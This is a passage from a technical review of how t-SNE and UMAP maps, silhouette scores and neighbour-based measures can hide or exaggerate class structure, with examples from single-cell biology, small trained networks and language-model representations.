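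| Newsgroup posts (20NG) | −0.17 ± 0.00 | −0.18 ± 0.01 |

Changing only the points' starting positions takes the Macosko data from some structure to none by the customary cut-offs. The newsgroup scores hardly changed, so not every low score is caused by poor starting positions.

The random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, affects UMAP even when the starting layout is fixed. *Harnessing Data Asymmetry* (2026) notes that negative sampling is random and that running the program on several processor threads adds more randomness. The seed seems to matter little with a PCA start, since the scores in the table varied by 0.04 or less. With a random start, the seed also determines the initial positions, and the scores from two runs can easily differ by 0.1. A researcher comparing a model's layers should therefore use the same settings and an informed start for every layer,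 and repeat each map with several seeds.

### Where class information can disappear

t-SNE and UMAP can lose a class difference either when they build the graph or when they lay it out. P shows how both can happen.

P's position in the full space identifies its class, because its third coordinate is 1. When UMAP builds the graph, it replaces P's coordinates with a list of three neighbours, two of which belong to class B. The weights retain a little information about the class, because P's link to its class A neighbour is slightly stronger than its link to the class B point diagonally opposite (0.51 against 0.49). In a large dataset, the layout would give links of these two strengths almost identical targets, and this information would be lost too.

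The same thing can happen in a language model. In the test by Sun and colleagues, a point's nearest neighbours revealed much less than a linear probe did about the character the model was playing. A UMAP graph built from those neighbours would lack much of the information that the probe found.

The layout may mix classes that the graph keeps apart. Böhm and colleagues measured what share of a digit's 15 nearest neighbours were still among its 15 nearest on the map. The average was 34%, or about five neighbours, for ordinary t-SNE and 12% with the attraction multiplied by four. UMAP's results were close to 12%. A 7 can lose its original neighbours and still be surrounded by other 7s, so these figures don't show that the digits were mixed up.

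Laplacian eigenmaps, a spectral method that calculates a map directly from the graph, gives a clearer example of loss. On Böhm and colleagues' two-dimensional map, the digits 4, 7 and 9 overlapped completely. Further coordinates calculated from the same graph separated them, so the graph contained the distinction but two dimensions were too few to show it.

A researcher can tell which stage mixed the classes by checking how often a point's nearest neighbours share its class, first in the full space and then on the map. If the classes are mixed only on the map, the layout caused it. If they are already mixed in the full space, changing the seed or min_dist is unlikely to help, though a probe may still separate them. Both kinds of loss support the conclusion in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) that these maps are unsuitable for judging how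 separate classes are.

### Supervised UMAP

UMAP also has a supervised version, described in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021). The user supplies the class labels along with the data, and UMAP weakens the links between points with different labels before it draws the map. This can produce a tidy picture of known classes, but it can't show that the classes were separate in the representations, because the labels helped to separate them on the map.

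In the box, supervised UMAP would weaken P's two links to class B and keep its link to class A, so the classes would tend to move apart on the map. If someone swapped the labels of P and the point below it by mistake, supervised UMAP would weaken the links between the new classes instead, and the map would tend to separate the wrong groups just as clearly. Random labels could also produce visible groups, and a high silhouette score on such a map would partly measure how well the algorithm separated the labels it was given.

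Separation on a supervised map is meaningful only for held-out points. The researcher has to fit the map on one set of labelled examples, add new examples without their labels, and check whether they are placed near examples of their own class. The map is then working as a classifier, and its accuracy on the new examples is better evidence than its appearance.

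## When two-dimensional maps mislead and when they can be trusted

The second step of the inference assumes that classes overlapping on a map are also mixed in the full space. Readers often also assume that classes that look well separated on a map are far apart in the full space. Both assumptions can fail, although a map is reliable under some conditions.

### Different data with the same map

t-SNE produces the same maps if every squared distance in the data grows by the same amount, C. Each term in its formula for the probabilities then becomes

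exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) · exp(−C / 2σ²)

The last factor is the same for all of a point's neighbours, so it cancels when t-SNE divides by the sum. The probabilities and the maps therefore stay the same.

The silhouette score, however, can change enormously. Suppose that any two points are 1 apart if they belong to the same cluster and 10 apart if they don't:

| Added to every squared distance | Distance within a cluster | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
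|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 14.14 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 100.00 | 100.50 | 0.005 |

t-SNE produces the same maps for all three datasets. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, by Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, proves a general version of this result. For any dataset, any division of it into groups and any chosen fraction, there is a second dataset with exactly the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity but only that fraction of the original silhouette score. The paper also shows that a single map with a perfect score of 1 can come from datasets with any score between 0 and 1.

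The second dataset is called an impostor, and one was made from a standard set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE maps of the original and the impostor were hard to tell apart, although the clusters in the impostor data were much weaker.

An impostor has more cluster structure than its silhouette score suggests. One way to make an impostor is to give each point a new dimension of its own and move the point by √(C/2) along it. Any two points then differ in two of the new dimensions, which adds C to their squared distance. The original coordinates don't change, so a flat boundary that separated the clusters before still separates them. Each point's neighbours also stay in the same order of distance. The clusters in the map are therefore present in the data, though the map exaggerates how far apart they are relative to their size.

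t-SNE is largely unaffected when a similar amount is added to every squared distance. This can be useful because random noise in many dimensions has that effect. Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the distances between points became almost equal, but the t-SNE map looked much the same.

Maps are most likely to mislead when all the points are almost equally far apart, because tiny differences then determine the picture. In another test, the researchers started with 200 points that were all exactly 1 apart, so there were no clusters. They produced very different maps by changing the squared distances by no more than about 1%. They also proved that every map t-SNE can produce, including perfectly clustered ones, can come from data arbitrarily close to equidistant. They chose these small changes deliberately,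 and random noise won't usually produce neat clusters. But many real datasets with thousands of dimensions do have nearly equal distances between points.

Running PCA first removes the exact equivalence between a dataset and its impostor, but in tests with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

### Clusters and classes that a map hides

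A map can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the average position of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points. PCA still showed the clusters, since a point at the average doesn't change the directions of greatest variance.

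The added point does so much damage because, in a space with this many dimensions, it is closer to most points than they are to one another. It becomes their nearest neighbour and takes up much of the probability that t-SNE would otherwise assign to other points in their cluster.

t-SNE can erase the difference between a dataset with clusters and one without. In one dataset, all points are 1 apart, so the silhouette score is 0 for any grouping. In another, points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 1.73 apart, which gives a score of 0.42. A point added at the average position of either dataset is less than 1 away from every other point, so it becomes their nearest neighbour. At a perplexity of 1, t-SNE gives all of a point's probability to its nearest neighbour, so the two datasets then produce identical probabilities and no t-SNE map can distinguish them.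 People don't normally use a perplexity of 1, but the researchers saw similar damage at typical settings.

They also tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, using vectors of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points, about 10% of the data, could halve the silhouette score of the articles on the t-SNE map. They made each point by averaging the centre of a large cluster with ten random articles, to link articles on different topics. An ordinary dataset is unlikely to contain so many harmful points, so this result is best read as a warning about what a small share of unusual inputs can do.

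Distant outliers had the opposite effect. Adding 1,100 of them to the same articles left the topics as clear as before, because t-SNE placed them among the articles. This is a problem when the outliers are the class of interest. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 were fraudulent and lay far from the rest. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the legitimate records. A researcher who saw only the t-SNE map could easily have concluded that the 30 measurements in each record contained no sign of fraud.

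### How UMAP does on the same tests

Bergam and colleagues also ran preliminary tests of UMAP, in which the blood cells and their impostor produced similar maps, except that the clusters changed position. Adding the same amount to every squared distance changes the weights in UMAP's graph but not each point's list of neighbours, and the layout depends much more on the list than on the weights.

UMAP was also extremely unstable on points that were almost equally far apart. A single point at the average position affected UMAP less than t-SNE in a test with 1,000 points in 2,000 dimensions, but several such points could still change the shapes of the clusters considerably. UMAP may handle distant outliers worse than t-SNE, because it often places them deep inside a cluster, while t-SNE tends to leave them at the edge.

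### The dimensions that neighbourhoods need

t-SNE and UMAP aim to keep neighbours together, so judging them by distances might seem unfair. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked whether any method could preserve even the neighbours in two dimensions.

A map can be said to preserve a graph of neighbouring points if, for some radius r, linked points are less than r apart on the map and unlinked points are at least αr apart. If α is 1, a reader can recover the graph exactly by linking all points less than r apart. If α is less than 1, some unlinked points can be closer together than some linked ones.

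For almost all graphs, the number of dimensions required grows with the logarithm of the number of points, even if α is small and the map can use any measure of distance. With ordinary straight-line distance and an α of 1, it grows in proportion to the number of points. Snoeck and colleagues cite an older result that the number of dimensions required is at least one fifteenth of the number of points, which means at least 667 dimensions for 10,000 points.

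These results apply only loosely to real data. In a typical graph of 10,000 points, each point has about 5,000 neighbours, whereas UMAP uses 15 by default. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also studied graphs in which every point has the same small number of links. For 10,000 points with 16 links each and an α of 1, their formula gives a minimum of about 1.6 dimensions, which doesn't rule out a flat map. (The formula allows any measure of distance, so an ordinary map may need more.)

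Graphs of real data are also far from random. If two points are both neighbours of a third, they are likely to be neighbours of each other. Some simple graphs, such as chains and rings, are easy to draw. If every class formed a separate group in which all points were linked, the groups could be shown on a line.

The researchers also studied random graphs with built-in clusters. When the clusters are very distinct, the lower bound depends mainly on the number of clusters. But if α is above 1, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of points, no matter how distinct the clusters are. A two-dimensional map of a large dataset will therefore probably get many neighbours wrong, but, as with the handwritten digits, these errors needn't mix up the classes.

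### Guarantees for well-separated clusters

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2019) and *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) prove that if the data contain sufficiently compact and well-separated clusters, t-SNE will show them. The 2018 paper proves this for a wide range of cluster shapes.

These guarantees make part of the second step valid. If t-SNE meets the conditions of the proofs and two classes overlap on its map, the classes can't be compact clusters with a wide gap between them, though they could still be separable in other ways.

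The proof by Arora and colleagues also requires a large separation between clusters. Bergam and colleagues report that Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) collected real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. None of these datasets met the proof's conditions. A clearly clustered map can also come from data with very weak clusters, as the impostors show.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

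Single-cell biologists have argued about these maps more than anyone. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) concluded that two-dimensional maps do more harm than good in exploring single-cell data.

The researchers first compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full space. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists share about 14 cells. The maps also poorly reflected which cell types were most similar. When the researchers ranked the types by distance, the rankings on the map and in the full space had a correlation of 0.4 or lower.

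Chari and Pachter also argue that such distortion is unavoidable, since preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. But that number matches a standard formula, 8 ln(n)/ε², for how many dimensions are enough to preserve the distances in any dataset of n points to within a fraction ε. Many datasets need far fewer, so the number is better evidence against trusting two-dimensional maps in general than against the map of a particular dataset.

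Their tests of mixing are the most relevant to the second step. The tests used cells from mouse embryos grown either inside or outside the uterus, and measured how many of each cell's neighbours came from the same group. With one method of preparing the data, the groups were well mixed in the full space but looked more separate on the map. With another, the full space contained completely unmixed populations, but the map showed the groups as well mixed.

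The same problem affected a comparison of two methods for merging data from different experiments. Both mixed the experiments to a similar degree in the full space, but in the UMAP plots one appeared to mix them well and the other to keep them apart.

Chari and Pachter built Picasso, a neural network that arranges cells in any chosen shape, such as an elephant. They measured how well the elephant, t-SNE and UMAP maps preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant scored about as well as the other two, or better.

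Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but argued that its two measures test only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They added measures of neighbours and cell types, using each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on the map predict the cell's type | Over 90% | Under 62% |
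| Neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the full space | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

The silhouette scores of t-SNE and UMAP were also more than 0.3 higher than those of PCA and the elephant. The elephant is clearly worse on these measures, which undermines the claim that t-SNE and UMAP are just as arbitrary. The table also confirms that a map can lose most of a cell's exact neighbours and still place it among cells of its own type.

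One disagreement that is harder to settle is whether neighbours on the map predict a cell's label as well as neighbours in higher-dimensional versions of the data. Chari and Pachter found that they were consistently worse, while Lause and colleagues found that they were about as good or better. The two groups used mostly different datasets, and Chari and Pachter used 50 neighbours while Lause and colleagues used ten. Using more neighbours makes rare types harder to identify, which may explain part of the difference.

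The silhouette scores were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full space. Lause and colleagues suggest that the full space has so many dimensions that its distances become less meaningful, and that preserving those distances may be undesirable.

The cell types in these datasets came from clustering the same gene measurements, which gives t-SNE and UMAP an advantage. To check whether this affected their results, Lause and colleagues simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusions. The maps can therefore recover real groups, but the simulation doesn't cover labels that have little to do with the main groups in the data, and "true statement" may be such a label.

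Lause and colleagues discuss only the elephant argument, not the experiments on mixing. They agree with Chari and Pachter that maps distort distances and shouldn't be used for further calculations. Unlike Chari and Pachter, they recommend using maps to form hypotheses, as long as researchers then check those hypotheses in the full space.

Researchers in the wider field still disagree about how much to trust these maps. Bergam and colleagues cite two publications for this point, including *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review by Cyril de Bodt and 20 others, among them Kobak and UMAP's co-creator McInnes.

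### A pattern that held up in language models

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* gives an example of a map that appears to show real structure. Every layer of GPT-2 and LLaMA has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers ran passages from old books through both models and mapped the outputs of the two components in the middle layers. On the UMAP maps, the attention and MLP outputs occupied distinct regions.

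Several checks make this result convincing. UMAP didn't receive the component labels. The researchers fitted each map to 100,000 vectors and then used it to plot 500,000 vectors from a separate random sample, so the separation wasn't limited to the vectors used to fit the map. The separation also appeared in both models and in repeated runs. PCA, which has very different weaknesses from UMAP, separated the components too, although the researchers averaged the vectors over many passages before plotting them.

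The same maps showed the broad pattern reliably, but not how close two particular points were. Two small groups of outliers from LLaMA landed almost on top of each other. One consisted of a single full stop at the end of a recipe's heading, "Russian Pancakes", and the other mostly of vertical bars from another text. The researchers noticed that this overlap was false only because they went back to the original vectors. The cosine similarity between the full stop's vector and that of one of the bars was only about 0.08, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

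### Which tasks suit t-SNE and UMAP

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the use of interactive graphics to analyse data, and compared the task in each paper with the method it used. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. The researchers used earlier experiments and user studies to judge which methods suit each of seven tasks. They considered t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but preferred PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which preserves all the distances in the data as closely as possible, for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, cluster density and class separability.

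They exclude class separability because t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate the distances between classes. They accept that both methods can show well how mixed the classes are. The mouse embryo results suggest some caution even about mixing, since the maps there showed too much of it in some cases and too little in others.

PCA isn't a safe replacement for every purpose, as its map of the flat box showed. Jeon and colleagues are concerned with how far apart classes are, which PCA does show more accurately. But no two-dimensional map is enough to determine whether any boundary exists. Jeon and colleagues describe their pairing of methods and tasks as a reasonable rule of thumb that doesn't always apply.

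Their advice on outliers also conflicts with the fraud example. The advice relies partly on a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, whereas Bergam and colleagues call t-SNE the wrong tool for detecting outliers. Both can be right because the data differ. A few isolated points may be easy to spot on a map, even though t-SNE can place 50 distant points in the main group.

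Papers often used t-SNE and UMAP for unsuitable tasks, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. About half of the uses of PCA and MDS were also unsuitable. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 71 papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business, which likewise found that researchers often misinterpret maps.

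Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a readable or attractive picture with well-separated classes or clusters. A published map with clear separation may therefore be the best of many attempts.

### Measuring how faithful a map is

Researchers can check a map against the full space with two standard measures, as *Visual Cluster Separation Using High-Dimensional Sharpened Dimensionality Reduction* (2021) explains. Trustworthiness falls when the map contains false neighbours, points that are close on the map but not in the full space. Continuity falls when neighbours are missing because the map has separated points that are close in the full space.

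*Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives the formula for trustworthiness as

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σ (r − k)

where n is the number of points and k is the number of neighbours to check. The sum covers every false neighbour of every point, and r is that neighbour's rank in the full space, so that the 500th-closest point has r = 500. Continuity uses the same formula with missing neighbours and their ranks on the map.

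A map can have a high trustworthiness score (T) and still contain serious errors. In a map of 1,000 points, scored on each point's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10), T is still 0.95 if every point has one false neighbour that was only the 500th-closest in the full space. Placing all the points at random gives a T of about 0.5, so that is the baseline rather than 0.

Neither trustworthiness nor continuity uses class labels, so a perfect score doesn't show that the map has kept the classes apart. On the PCA map of the flat box, every point has the same three nearest neighbours as in the full space. Both scores are therefore 1 for k = 3, yet the map completely hides the classes. This can happen because a point's nearest neighbours don't reveal its class, even in the full space.

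Other measures use the labels, such as neighbourhood hit, which is the average share of a point's nearest neighbours on the map that have its label. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a neighbourhood hit of 0.911 for UMAP on images of handwritten digits and 0.922 for its own method. The paper uses datasets chosen for their well-defined classes, because such measures can be unreliable when classes don't form clusters in the full space. In that case, a low value could mean that the map mixed the classes or that they were already mixed.

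In *Classes are not Clusters* (2023), Jeon, Kuo and colleagues measure how well the classes match clusters in the full space and on the map, then compare the results. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes the two resulting scores. Label-Trustworthiness falls when classes that are well separated in the full space are less separated on the map, and Label-Continuity falls when the map separates classes more than the full space does.

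These scores test the second step directly. When two classes overlap on a map, a low Label-Trustworthiness score means the map has lost a separation that exists in the full space. A high score means the classes don't form separate clusters in the full space either. The scores measure only clustering, so the classes might still lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

A point's label can also differ from its neighbours' labels because the label is wrong or because the input is ambiguous enough for more than one label to be reasonable. As *KG-Neighbor* (2026) points out, a researcher can't tell from the mismatch alone which class is correct.

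### Finding out whether the graph or the layout lost the classes

van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, offer a more detailed diagnosis than the comparison of neighbours described earlier. They examine the graph itself, before t-SNE or UMAP draws anything.

They use two measures. A point's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to points of its own class. Its recall measures how well it is connected to the rest of its class:

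recall = T / (T + αF + (1 − α)G)

T is the number of points of its own class that it links to directly, and F is the number that it doesn't. G is the number that it can't reach even indirectly, through a chain of links that stays within the class. The user chooses α, between 0 and 1. At 0, recall is perfect if such chains connect the whole class. At 1, every point needs a direct link to every other member of its class. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the work on neighbourhoods above.)

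In the UMAP graph of the flat box, each point has three links, with weights of 1.00 and 0.49 to the other class and 0.51 to its own. Its precision is 0.51 / 2.00, or about 0.26. The other two members of its class are at the far end of the box and are not linked to it, so at α = 0 its recall is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33. Both values are low, so the graph does not preserve the classes even before UMAP draws the map.

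van der Hoorn and colleagues tested t-SNE on three clearly separate clusters of 50 points each. The best perplexity was neither very small nor very large:

| Perplexity | Precision | Recall (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | Very low |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 149 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

At a perplexity of 2, each class split into many small, separate clusters on the map. When the perplexity was raised to 149 on the same data, most of the link weight joined points from different classes.

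The measures can also expose errors in the layout. The researchers ran UMAP on 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain, labelled by anatomy as eight bundles. On one map, one bundle appeared in two pieces with another bundle between them. Recall for the split bundle was very high, which meant the graph had connected the whole bundle and the layout had split it. A second run with the same settings kept it in one piece. Some of its points had lower precision because they were linked to the other bundle, so the two really were close. The silhouette score was higher on the second map, but the score alone couldn't have shown which map matched the graph better.

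Other bundles were in pieces because the graph had too few links. The best overall t-SNE perplexity for holding the bundles together was 606, far above the usual default of 30. One bundle needed 1,331 to become fully connected, but at that setting some of the others moved closer together, so no single map showed every class well.

In a final example, the graph itself mixed the classes. The data were 735 recordings of six human activities, with 561 measurements each. With UMAP's default settings, one activity had a precision of 0.97, but two others had many links to each other, and so did the remaining three. The map therefore showed about three groups rather than six. When van der Hoorn and colleagues used an algorithm to divide the data into three clusters, the graph matched these much better than it matched the activities. They concluded that the labels might not correspond to clusters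 in the data. This explains why the map couldn't show six groups, but it doesn't show whether a classifier could distinguish all six activities using the same measurements.

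## Why separable classes need not form clusters

The third step of the inference assumes that if two classes are mixed in the full space, the model has not encoded the difference between them. "Mixed" usually means that the classes can't be distinguished by distance, because the silhouette score is near 0 or a point's nearest neighbours come from both classes. A flat boundary can still divide such classes, sometimes almost perfectly.

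### What linear separability means

Two classes, A and B, are linearly separable if there is a list of weights w and a threshold c such that

w · x > c for every x in A, and w · x < c for every x in B

Here x is a representation made up of D numbers, and w · x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D. The points where this sum equals c form the hyperplane between the classes. In practice, researchers allow a few points to fall on the wrong side.

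The definition sets no condition on the distances between points. Suppose points fill a square evenly, with class A in the left half and class B in the right. A vertical line separates the classes perfectly, but there is no gap between them and the points form no clusters.

A neural network layer typically rescales its input and then takes many weighted sums of it, so a distinction that one weighted sum can recover is easy for the next layer to use.

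### Stretching one axis

An invertible linear change of coordinates, such as rotating the space or stretching an axis, multiplies every representation by a matrix M whose effect the inverse matrix M⁻¹ can undo. If the weights w separate the original classes, the weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw separate the transformed ones, because they give every point the same weighted sum as before. The best linear rule is therefore as accurate after the change as before, but the distances between points can be very different.

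Suppose class A has points at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and class B has points at (0, h) and (1, h). All four points have the same silhouette value, which depends on the height h:

| Height h | a | b | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.51 | −0.49 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.02 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 100.00 | 0.99 |

A horizontal line halfway up separates the classes at every height h. Each point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class when h is below 1 and to its own class when h is above 1.

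### Two classes in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud in D = 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The class means are d = 4 apart along the first direction and identical in the other 999.

The best linear rule uses only the first coordinate, with a threshold halfway between the class means, 2 standard deviations from each. It classifies 97.7% of points correctly.

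The silhouette score depends on all 1,000 coordinates. For two points in the same class, the difference in each coordinate has a variance of 2, so their squared distance averages 2D = 2,000. For points in different classes, the gap between the means adds d² = 16, which makes 2,016. In this many dimensions, the average distance is very close to the square root of the average squared distance, so:

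a ≈ √2,000 = 44.72

b ≈ √2,016 = 44.90

s ≈ (44.90 − 44.72) / 44.90 = 0.004

When d² is small compared with D, this simplifies to s ≈ d²/(4D). The same classes score about 0.7 on the first coordinate alone. The other 999 coordinates reduce the score to nearly zero, but the linear rule ignores them.

The average silhouette score does not show how many of the individual values are positive. In this example, a point's value is positive if the point is closer to the centre of its own class than to the centre of the other, that is, if it is on the correct side of the boundary. With enough points, about 97.7% of the values are therefore positive, though all are tiny.

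Nearest neighbours reveal the classes only slightly better than the average silhouette score does. The squared distances from any one point to the members of a class have a standard deviation of about √(6D), or 77. The other points' distances from their class centre contribute 2D to the variance, and their directions 4D. The class gap of 16 is about a fifth of this spread, so many members of the other class are closer than many members of the point's own class. With 1,000 points per class, about 64% of a point's 15 nearest neighbours share its class, compared with 50% by chance.

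More than a third of the links in such a graph would join points from different classes, so UMAP would have little basis for separating the classes. The map would probably show a single cloud in which the colours are mixed, at best unevenly.

If the means are instead 15 apart, the class gap in squared distance is 225, nearly three times the spread. Almost all of a point's neighbours then share its class, so a map should show two separate clusters. The full-space silhouette is still only about 0.05, which counts as no structure under the usual cut-offs.

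| | Means 4 apart | Means 15 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear rule | 97.7% | Almost exactly 100% |
| Class gap in squared distance | 16 | 225 |
| Spread of squared distances | 77 | 77 to 83 |
| Nearest neighbours in the same class | About 64% | Almost all |
| Silhouette score in the full space | 0.004 | 0.05 |

The class gap exceeds the spread once d is greater than (6D)^(1/4), which is 8.8 for 1,000 dimensions. Arora and colleagues proved that t-SNE shows round Gaussian clusters if the means are about D^(1/4) apart, a distance that grows with D in the same way. For 1,000 dimensions it is 5.6, but this is only a rough guide because it leaves out logarithmic factors. With the linear rule, a gap of 4 gives 97.7% accuracy in any number of dimensions. As D grows, there is a widening range of gaps at which a boundary separates the classes well but neighbours and maps barely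 show them.

Visible clusters don't guarantee linear separability either. Arora and colleagues also studied two Gaussian clouds with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other. They proved that, when the data has many dimensions, t-SNE can show the inner cloud as a nearly complete cluster. If the outer cloud is twice as wide, the best flat boundary classifies only about 58% of points correctly.

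### Why distances become alike

In the Gaussian example, the average distance between two points in a class is √(2D), which grows with the number of dimensions, D. The spread of the distances from a given point stays at about 0.87, which is roughly a fifth of the average distance in 10 dimensions but only 2% in 1,000. This effect, called distance concentration, happens because each distance adds up many independent differences, and the large and small ones tend to balance out.

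Li and Mossel (2026) proved in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that if all points are exactly the same distance apart, and there are too many to keep equally spaced on the map, t-SNE's loss is lowest when every point lands on the same spot. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are almost equally far apart, the layout with the lowest loss puts nearly all of them in a tiny region. Even if that region is enlarged, most points still have a close neighbour on the map that is far away in the full space.

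Li and Mossel then removed a band around the sphere's equator, leaving two caps that a flat boundary separates with a margin. Their result still holds, yet the theorem by Arora and colleagues suggests that t-SNE should show two clusters. Li and Mossel's numerical examples mainly support a combination of the two results. t-SNE places the points very close together, but enlarging the map shows that the caps are separate and that points within each cap are misplaced. The results also concern different stages of t-SNE, since Li and Mossel study the lowest possible loss and Arora and colleagues study the map after early exaggeration.

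Real representations vary locally in far fewer directions than independent noise in 1,000 dimensions. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) estimated the number of these directions, called the intrinsic dimension, at between 4 and 22 for representations in the Llama and Mistral models, although the vectors contain thousands of numbers. Distance concentration alone may therefore explain only part of a low silhouette score in a language model.

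### How a few directions dominate distances

Distances can also miss a class difference because other differences are much larger. If the noise varies between directions, D in the silhouette formula becomes V, the total variance within a class:

s ≈ d²/(4V)

When two classes are equal in size and differ only slightly, the silhouette score is roughly the share of the total variance that the class label explains. A label that explains 5% of the variance will score about 0.05, however accurately a boundary can separate the classes.

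A single noisy direction can lower the silhouette score. Suppose one of the 999 uninformative directions in the first Gaussian example has a standard deviation of 50 instead of 1. That direction then accounts for 71% of the variance within each class and cuts the score by more than half, but the linear rule is still right 97.7% of the time.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found directions like this in four early language models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Each representation had 768 numbers. In XLNet's last layer, one of them averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When they removed that number and recomputed the cosine similarities of many pairs of tokens, the new values explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the similarities recomputed without three of the numbers explained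 23%. Results for Euclidean distance were similar.

The dominant numbers were strongly correlated with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. When a researcher saves the vector of the last token, that token's position is the length of the input, so texts of similar length might be close together regardless of content. Timkey and van Schijndel didn't test this directly, but they set individual numbers to zero, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and found that the numbers that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions.

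Later models have extreme values too. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a few values thousands of times larger than the median. They appear in the same few dimensions for different inputs, but mostly at the first token or at a delimiter. The vector of an ordinary last token may therefore contain none of them, but if only some inputs in a dataset end with a delimiter, that alone could produce two clusters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that a model can tolerate such values because each layer normalises its input first, so one value can become very large without much effect on what the layer computes.

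A simple remedy is to standardise the representations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity. Standardising is invertible, so it preserves linear separability. It wouldn't help in the original Gaussian example, though, because the noise there is already equal in every direction.

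### Features that a network computes but a map hides

Experiments with known features show that this can happen in trained networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd.

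The networks got both facts right on every held-out list. Their final step was a linear classification of the last internal representation, so both facts must have been linearly separable there. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed these experiments, reports that the easy fact explained over 50% of the variance in that representation and the hard one only about 5%. By the approximation above, the silhouette scores would be about 0.4 for the easy fact and 0.05 for the hard one.

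A PCA map of the representation showed two clean clusters for the easy fact and no visible pattern for the hard one. When the researchers kept only the top two components, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy fact but fell to chance on the hard one, and it remained at chance until they kept at least four components. t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA when there was only one easy fact to learn, but with enough easy facts it also failed to show the hard one.

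The researchers also confirmed that the network used the faint signal. Shifting each representation along the direction for the hard fact reversed the network's answer about that fact without changing its answer about the easy one.

The order of learning explains part of the imbalance. Training the network on the hard fact first narrowed the gap, though the easy fact still dominated. The easier feature does not always dominate, however. In one image experiment, a ResNet represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. A feature's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how well the network has learned it.

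Speech models may also encode classes that are separable but don't form clear clusters. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) computed silhouette scores for 37 Dutch speech sounds after reducing the representations to 36 dimensions with either PCA or linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the labels to find weighted sums that separate the classes. The scores were significantly higher with LDA, even on speakers not used to fit it. The researchers suggest that the information specific to Dutch may occupy a small part of the space. For whole words, PCA and LDA gave similar scores, so word identity seems to be prominent enough for distances to show it.

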